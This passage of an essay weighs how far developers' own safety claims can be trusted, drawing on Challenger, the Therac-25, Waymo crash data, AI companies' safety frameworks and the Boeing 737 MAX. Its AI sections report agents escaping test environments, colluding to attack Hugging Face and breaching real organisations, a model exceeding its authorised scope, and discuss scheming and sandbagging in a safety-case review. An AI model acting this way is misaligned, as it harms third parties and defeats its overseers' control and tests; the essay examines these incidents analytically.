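Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early missions. In 2011 NASA analysts used what the programme had learned since to estimate the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, the chance of the 24 successful flights before *Challenger* would have been 8%. Either NASA was lucky or the later estimate is somewhat too high.

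The Shuttle's 24 successful flights before *Challenger* was lost helped to persuade managers that it was safe. On several of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which were not designed to erode. Officials noted that the worst relevant erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which shows that the design is flawed even though the bridge is still standing. Similarly, pieces of insulating foam had struck Shuttles without causing a disaster before *Columbia* was lost.

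On the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly. They feared that cold would stiffen the seals, and the forecast was far below the 53°F of the coldest previous launch. NASA officials challenged their evidence, which was thin because seals had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then conferred separately, overruled the engineers and recommended launching. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that the people involved were following their organisations' normal rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

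The warning from Thiokol's engineers went against their own interest, because their employer depended on NASA's business. The company's official answer left that warning out. Someone who asks what "the developer" thinks may therefore get the opinion of whoever has the authority to speak. At Thiokol, that opinion differed from the opinion of the people who knew the seals best.

### A number for the wrong fault

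AECL's own engineers estimated in their fault tree for the Therac-25 that the computer had a one in 100 billion chance of selecting the wrong energy and a four in a billion chance of selecting the wrong mode. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would support an upper limit of only about one failure per 900 hours.

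Leveson and Turner give no unit for AECL's probabilities. If the figures are per treatment, and the eleven machines gave a million treatments in total (a generous estimate), then the six overdoses occurred at a rate 1,500 times the larger figure. AECL could fairly say that its analysis excluded software errors and that the numbers might be right for the hardware faults it covered. But a hospital needs to know how often the machine will harm a patient, whatever the cause.

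The company's claim to have made the machine 100,000 times safer had a similar flaw. After the overdose in Hamilton in July 1985, AECL suspected a small switch that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they found and corrected weaknesses in the switch system. AECL then announced the improvement to its customers, although it told the US Food and Drug Administration that it could not be "firm on the exact cause of the accident". Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably a software error, in which case AECL had greatly reduced the risk from a fault that had not injured anyone.

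Outsiders gave AECL more cautious advice. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked for one too, and also wanted the machine to shut down fully after certain dose errors. AECL did not install the device then. Instead of adding the full shutdown, it reduced the number of times an operator could restart a treatment with a single key from five to three. The first Yakima overdose happened in December 1985. At Tyler in March 1986, the operator saw an error message, pressed the key, and gave an already injured patient a second burst of radiation.

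The consultant and the regulator had not found the software fault and knew less about the machine than AECL did, but they had asked for safeguards that did not depend on knowing exactly what had gone wrong. Nobody can be sure that these changes would have prevented every later overdose.

AECL's earlier record would have misled a careful buyer. The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but it had separate circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. A physicist at the University of Chicago discovered the error only because fuses kept blowing whenever new students arrived and typed in unusual ways. The older machine's software had looked safe because the hardware blocked the effects of its errors, and AECL removed much of that hardware from the Therac-25. Thirty years later, the general lesson had been only partly learned. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls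 the hardware backups that remain.

### Driverless cars

Car crashes are common enough that people can check claims about them without waiting decades. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, regularly publishes comparisons of its cars' crashes with those it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas.

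| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 or 94 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal law requires and human drivers' crashes from police records. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This raises the human injury rate by nearly half, but even without it, Waymo's cars would have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison slightly unfair to its own cars.

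Waymo's employees have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, one of which covers 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes and repeat the analysis, but they still have to trust the company's mileage figures.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, who want to know which cars crash and don't sell taxi rides. Its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) independently analyzed the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and trivial incidents and keeping only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own.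 Results varied by city, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file federal reports. Because it doesn't use mileage, it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its results fit Waymo's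 finding that crashes at junctions fell most.

Critics mostly dispute how far the results apply. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow. Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way.

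In June 2025 Waymo also began to focus its public page on the most serious outcomes because, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), these measure safety most directly. That is a good reason, but the change also favoured the company, since an earlier study had found an 80% reduction in injury crashes and only a 55% reduction in police-reported ones. Readers can still download the figures for minor crashes.

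As with company-funded drug trials, Waymo's measurements deserve more trust than its publicity, which is less careful than its methods page. In September 2026 the company announced that the data were "unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injury. On its methods page, Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison between human and driverless crashes exists, and says that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not establish that a car is "safe enough".

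None of this shows whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have only three or four in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, and the national rate is a poor guide to city streets. Even if Waymo had no fatal crashes, that would show only that its true rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles. Two fatal crashes would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.1 to 2.7. With so few cases, the answer could depend on whether one counts a crash in which a speeding driver hits a stationary driverless car.

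It is reasonable to guess that a car that causes far fewer serious injuries also causes fewer deaths, though deaths might have different causes from injuries, especially on freeways, which the comparison excludes. Every car in the fleet also runs much the same software, so a faulty update could affect all of them at once, as a shared fault affects both pumps in a reactor.

### The cases that people investigate

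Accidents also determine which developers' claims people examine, so a fairly trustworthy group of developers can look terrible. Suppose 1,000 developers each make one product that is supposed to fail once in 10,000 years. The claim is right for 900 of the products, and the other 100 fail a hundred times as often. Over twenty years, the accurately rated products will have about two accidents in total and the others about twenty. Although 90% of the developers were right, someone who reads all 22 accident reports will find that the developer was badly wrong in about 90% of them.

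The Therac-25 and *Challenger* are famous because people died. Investigators also examined them far more closely than products that worked, and they would find missed warnings and awkward memos at almost any organisation they examined that closely. Feynman raised this problem when he asked whether an equally thorough investigation of *Challenger*'s main engines, which had worked perfectly, would have found the same carelessness as in the boosters.

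After the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman found that NASA had relaxed its safety standards for the Shuttle's engines as well as its boosters. NASA had originally let an engine part run for only half as long as two test samples had lasted. When turbine blades cracked early, officials gradually relaxed the rule until they counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely. But the Shuttle's flight software was in excellent order. A separate group tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Such errors had turned up only about six times in the programme's history. Few people outside NASA would have learned about either the engines or the software if the boosters had held.

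Some failures also stay hidden, which makes developers look better than they are. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the Food and Drug Administration learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. The first patient injured by the Therac-25, in Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The agency apparently heard about her injury only after the accidents in Texas the following year.

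Voluntary disclosure creates another bias in the developer's favour. Driverless-car companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo published enough data to calculate a crash rate. In the period IIHS studied, Waymo's rival Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough for a police report. Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and it later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Waymo's good results therefore provide little evidence about the safety of a competitor that doesn't publish its mileage.

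## AI developers' assessments of their own systems

AI companies replace their models so quickly that few models build up an operating record like that of a reactor or a Waymo car. A company therefore relies mostly on tests when deciding whether to release a model. It usually runs these tests under its own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

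A framework sets thresholds for what a model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether a model could help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Staff test new models for such abilities, and if a model may have crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. It then publishes a system card, a document describing the test results, the ways the model might cause harm, and the safeguards. Some companies also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

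The company makes nearly all the decisions in this process. It chooses which dangers to cover, sets the thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the results, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, but the developers still write these frameworks themselves. Outsiders mostly take part when a company invites them. In November 2026, for example, four organisations began assessments inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

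Published standards for car and aircraft software specify how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so each developer decides for itself how much is enough. They also examined a fragment of a safety case arguing that a model could not add to the risk of cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold, so a company would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If a full case had 100 parts and the company was 99.3% confident in each, it should be only about 50% confident in the whole.

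The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. A company can reach higher confidence by finding several separate arguments for the same conclusion, as the physicists did for black holes at the LHC. But Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that the worst harms would demand. OpenAI seems to agree that the methods are immature. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

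### Rewriting the target

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a new threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready. The company dropped that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the new version partly to thresholds that had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and the company doubted that it could provide the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI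 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes one executive as saying that it made little sense to keep unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund report the argument that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced it to buy very costly safeguards or to stop. An ambiguous test also makes it easy to check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one.

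Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the strictest safeguards moved from the first category to the second. In return, the company promised to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them, but it describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It kept the safeguards it already had.

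Anthropic also redefined a threshold for AI that does AI research. Previously, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable if a model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that by May Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its systems. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not show that Claude would have crossed the old threshold. But NASA's officials also relaxed their rule about cracked turbine blades as the cracks appeared, and a reader would want to know how close Claude was to the old threshold when Anthropic changed it.

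Critics objected most to Anthropic abandoning the pause, its commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the abandoned commitment as a question of trust. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, was not at the company when it made the original promises. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also complain that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold, and will effectively be "grading its own homework". An outsider has to review a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the published version.

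Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without similar ones. They would rather have an honest account of what the company will do than a promise it won't keep. Their view of the new policy is reasonable, but it also means that many readers had relied too much on the old one. A promise to pause is a forecast of how a company will behave when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one after 29 months without ever having paused under it.

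A developer can rewrite its target for good reasons and can make it stricter. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a serious accident and while its new model Astra was nearing the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. But frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to compare a model with the target. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026.

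### An outside review of a safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

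Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed this argument from outside the company. Six people worked on it for about one day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft, but they had little other contact with it. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then made its own list of ways the model could cause harm, checked the logic step by step, looked for counterexamples and weighed the test results. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter any tendency by the developer to look for evidence that it was safe.

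The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not find out whether that meant a small research group or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The case also did not explain what would make it expire. This mattered because the case relied partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which DeepMind was working to improve because it makes a model more useful.

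DeepMind's rule for deciding when to test again assumed that if a model stayed below an alert level, models the company developed before the next scheduled test would not reach the dangerous threshold. Such a rule depends on the company's forecast of its own progress, and even AI experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's claim that severe harm would require exceptional stealth, which rested on the argument that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. Nobody had been hiding anything, but the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The reviewers also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty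 code.

These examples are weaker than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike events were both accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerned deliberate deception. CrowdStrike does show that one bad change can do enormous damage if ordinary checks miss it. A scheming model might therefore need to deceive people only once, which could take much less skill than deceiving them for months.

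The reviewers weighed the test results by their likelihood ratios but did not publish numbers, because the estimates would have been too subjective and several tests overlapped. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth of top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had also not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. Deliberately performing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, would make a model look safer than it is.

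The reviewers thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing its tests and for stating its argument more explicitly than most developers do. They judged the case by the standard for a real release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research. They also have interests of their own, since one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method they used, and the paper concludes that the method works and that outside reviews are valuable. However, readers can check the main criticisms against DeepMind's published case.

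The French non-profit SaferAI, which also took part in the DeepMind review, had earlier rated companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found all of them far from strong, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). DeepMind objected that the ratings did not take all its safety work into account. This objection is fair and applies to any rating based on documents, since a company may do more or less than it writes down.

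### Agents that left their test environments

Companies test whether AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, can break into other systems. They run these tests in environments that are supposed to be isolated from the outside world. A company that puts a capable attacker in such an environment is showing a lot of confidence in the isolation, even if nobody writes down a failure rate. In 2026, two of the leading companies turned out to have been too confident.

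In July, agents in a test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

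The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). As with the Therac-25, those affected knew that something had gone wrong before the developer knew that its product was responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, some as early as April, that staff had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

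On 20 September, an OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training, despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's account. If such escapes happened at OpenAI only once every ten years on average, the chance of a second one within about ten weeks of the first would be about 2%. The company had been working to strengthen its isolation between the two.

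An outsider can't easily calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many tests stayed contained, and there were presumably a great many. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI also don't count as 1,200 separate trials, because they communicated and acted together. But the incidents do show that a developer can know a model well without knowing the limits of the system around it. Both companies designed these tests because they suspected, correctly, that their models could attack computers, but they were wrong about which computers the models could reach.

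OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, similarly concludes from the Hugging Face incident that the company could not rely on isolation alone. OpenAI has since added other barriers and a system that it says can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure is much easier to check than a claim about rare failures, because an outside assessor could give the order and time the response.

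### Admissions and pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met that threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

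The admission had a disadvantage for OpenAI, since the framework required stronger safeguards and the company restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities. It was also commercially useful. On 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, and rated it "Critical" too. Security firms pay for the ability that the rating describes, so a maker of hacking tools may gain by warning that they are powerful, unlike an oven maker warning that its ovens catch fire.

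OpenAI's training pauses were less useful as advertising. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company stopped its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. It stopped again for 11 days in September. OpenAI says it lost ground to its competitors by pausing, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But almost any company would stop to make repairs after a public accident, even if it mainly wanted to protect its reputation.

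A pause is stronger evidence that a company sincerely believes its models are dangerous when no public accident prompted it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a sincere company would pause after a public accident 95% of the time, and a company that only wants to look responsible would do so 80% of the time. The sincere company is then about 1.2 times as likely to pause after an accident. If the sincere company would pause without an accident 30% of the time, and the other only 5%, the sincere company is 6 times as likely to pause unprompted.

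OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is stronger evidence than the Critical rating, because OpenAI gave up sales and the reason was unflattering. It is still not conclusive, because a model that does things its user has not authorised is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and a company that cared only about customer complaints might have held it back too.

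Anthropic's delay in November looks more like an unprompted one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks a substantial loss in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Google, meanwhile, had released four new models since mid-October.

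The delay is limited, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research that will make up some of the lost time, and it describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The timing can also support either side. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. A slowdown could disappoint the new shareholders, but Anthropic had already raised their money.

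Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That may be true, but its track record also includes the times it didn't. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. An assessment of Anthropic's record should cover both dropping the pause commitment in February and delaying a model in November.

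Employees of AI companies have less to gain from a dramatic warning than the companies do. In July 2026 a group of employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and signing it risked annoying their employers. The letter also came before the first essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a slower pace, which appeared in September. An Anthropic employee who took that position afterwards would have been agreeing with the chief executive. The number of signatures is weak evidence, though, unless the signers made up their minds separately.

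An expensive pause shows that a company believes what it says, but the company may still be wrong about the danger. However, a developer's stake in its product usually biases it towards judging the product safe, so motivated reasoning is less likely to explain a costly conclusion that the product is unsafe than a conclusion that it is safe.

### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

Some critics think AI companies overstate the danger of their products, either to advertise how powerful the products are or to get rules that burden smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (steering regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain).

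A developer's warning can also advertise its products. Amodei's November essay mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in software companies including Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Investors apparently took the passage as news that Claude could replace those companies' products. This doesn't show that Amodei intended the effect, but if a company's warnings raise its customers' opinion of its products, issuing them harms the company less than it seems to.

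Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" let established firms write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam runs an AI company and so has a stake in the answer, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him. OpenAI's proposal in late November gives his argument some support. It would limit how far AI can exceed human abilities, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist concedes that different companies' figures are hard to compare.

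Parts of Amodei's proposal don't fit the accusation well. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the law to apply only to companies at or near the leading edge, and to let regulators stop them from training or releasing a model. He would also let individual states set stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm even if they obeyed the regulations. A firm looking for protection would more naturally ask for one lenient national rule and immunity from lawsuits. But smaller companies would face the same restrictions once they caught up, so the leaders could still benefit.

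Readers can tell sincere warnings from exaggerated ones partly by what they admit. A company that only wanted to advertise would call its model dangerously capable, because that is flattering. It would avoid unflattering admissions, such as being unable to keep the model inside its test environment or, as Anthropic disclosed, having found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic made both kinds of admission, although Hugging Face had already revealed the July attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

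Outsiders can also check some claims about capability. OpenAI said its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as highly severe, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, which it would have no evident reason to do if the flaws were not real, so OpenAI does not seem to have exaggerated on this point. The break-ins at real organisations are even harder to dismiss as marketing. They support the companies' warnings about cyberattacks and loss of control over agents, but are much weaker evidence for warnings about human extinction, which nobody can check in the same way.

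A company's warnings are informative only if they vary between models. OpenAI's ratings do, since it rated its previous cyber model "High" and reserved "Critical" for Astra and its successor. Warnings would be even more credible if the company said in advance what would make it withdraw them, and kept to those criteria when a rival released something better.

### What the developers know that outsiders don't

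The best argument for listening to AI companies is that outsiders know much less. The DeepMind reviewers spent part of their three months working out details that the company could have told them in an afternoon, such as which tools the model had and who would be using it. Their work totalled about four person-months. Anthropic, by comparison, is moving more than 100 people to safety projects in a single reorganisation. Its staff can test a model before release with the safeguards switched off, change the model's training and test it again.

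Developers can also assess their systems sooner than outsiders can. An outside review that takes three months may finish after the company has replaced the model. Company staff can see a problem during training and stop it, which readers of a system card cannot do. Several of the most worrying findings of 2026 came from the companies' own testing, including the results that held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

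AI developers' advantage in knowledge is largest on what a model did in a particular test, which a company with the records should usually know. The advantage is smaller on whether the result will hold in real use, because nobody has much experience of that yet. Developers have no such advantage on how much risk the public should accept, and even the companies now ask for less deference on that question. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Amodei argues that voluntary measures by companies like his own are not enough.

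## Delegated, hired and independent assessors

AI companies mostly judge their own systems, but in many industries the developer is not the only judge. The other assessor may be one of the developer's employees acting for a regulator, a firm the developer hires, or an independent body. An assessor close to the developer usually learns more but also has more to lose by reporting problems. American aircraft certification relies heavily on manufacturers' employees acting for the regulator.

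### Manufacturers' engineers acting for the regulator

The FAA must approve every airliner design, but it has far too few engineers to check each calculation. The law therefore lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether their colleagues' designs comply with its rules. In the years around the approval of its 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, overseen by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

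Flying has become very safe under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that between 1968 and 1977 airline passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 chance of being killed each time they boarded. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was one in 13.7 million, even though that period includes two 737 MAX crashes.

Delegation can't account for all of the fall in risk, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved, and other countries delegate in different ways. There is also no comparison group of airliners that government engineers checked in full. Still, the risk could hardly have fallen to a fortieth of its old level if manufacturers' employees had regularly approved lethal designs.

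Bad approvals are also hard to keep hidden in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither builds nor certifies aircraft, investigates American crashes and publishes its findings. Pilots and mechanics can report mistakes in confidence to a NASA-run system. Victims' families sue, and airlines can buy from another manufacturer. Few AI companies or makers of medical machines work under all these conditions.

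Assessors don't help unless someone acts on what they find. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes, but the FAA let the manufacturer fix the door voluntarily instead of ordering it to. Two years later the same kind of door failed on a flight from Paris, and 346 people died.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving a control surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a false sensor reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, until the crew lost control. The following March, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another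 false reading.

Boeing's analysts rated the risk of MCAS acting when it shouldn't as "major" in normal flight instead of "catastrophic". This made the FAA's limit on how often this could happen 10,000 times looser and allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface, without simulating the sensor failure that would make it move. On the real flights, that failure also made the control column shake and produced conflicting readings of speed and altitude.

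Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond within four seconds. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as "catastrophic", according to the final report of the House transportation committee (2020). Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator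 training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as weak oversight by the FAA. It cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing delegates who replied had perceived undue pressure. In a second report in 2021, the Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not ensure that the company's delegates were independent enough.

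Replacing the delegates with federal engineers would not have fully solved the problem, because Boeing could have withheld the same facts from them. The FAA also made poor decisions with information it had. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

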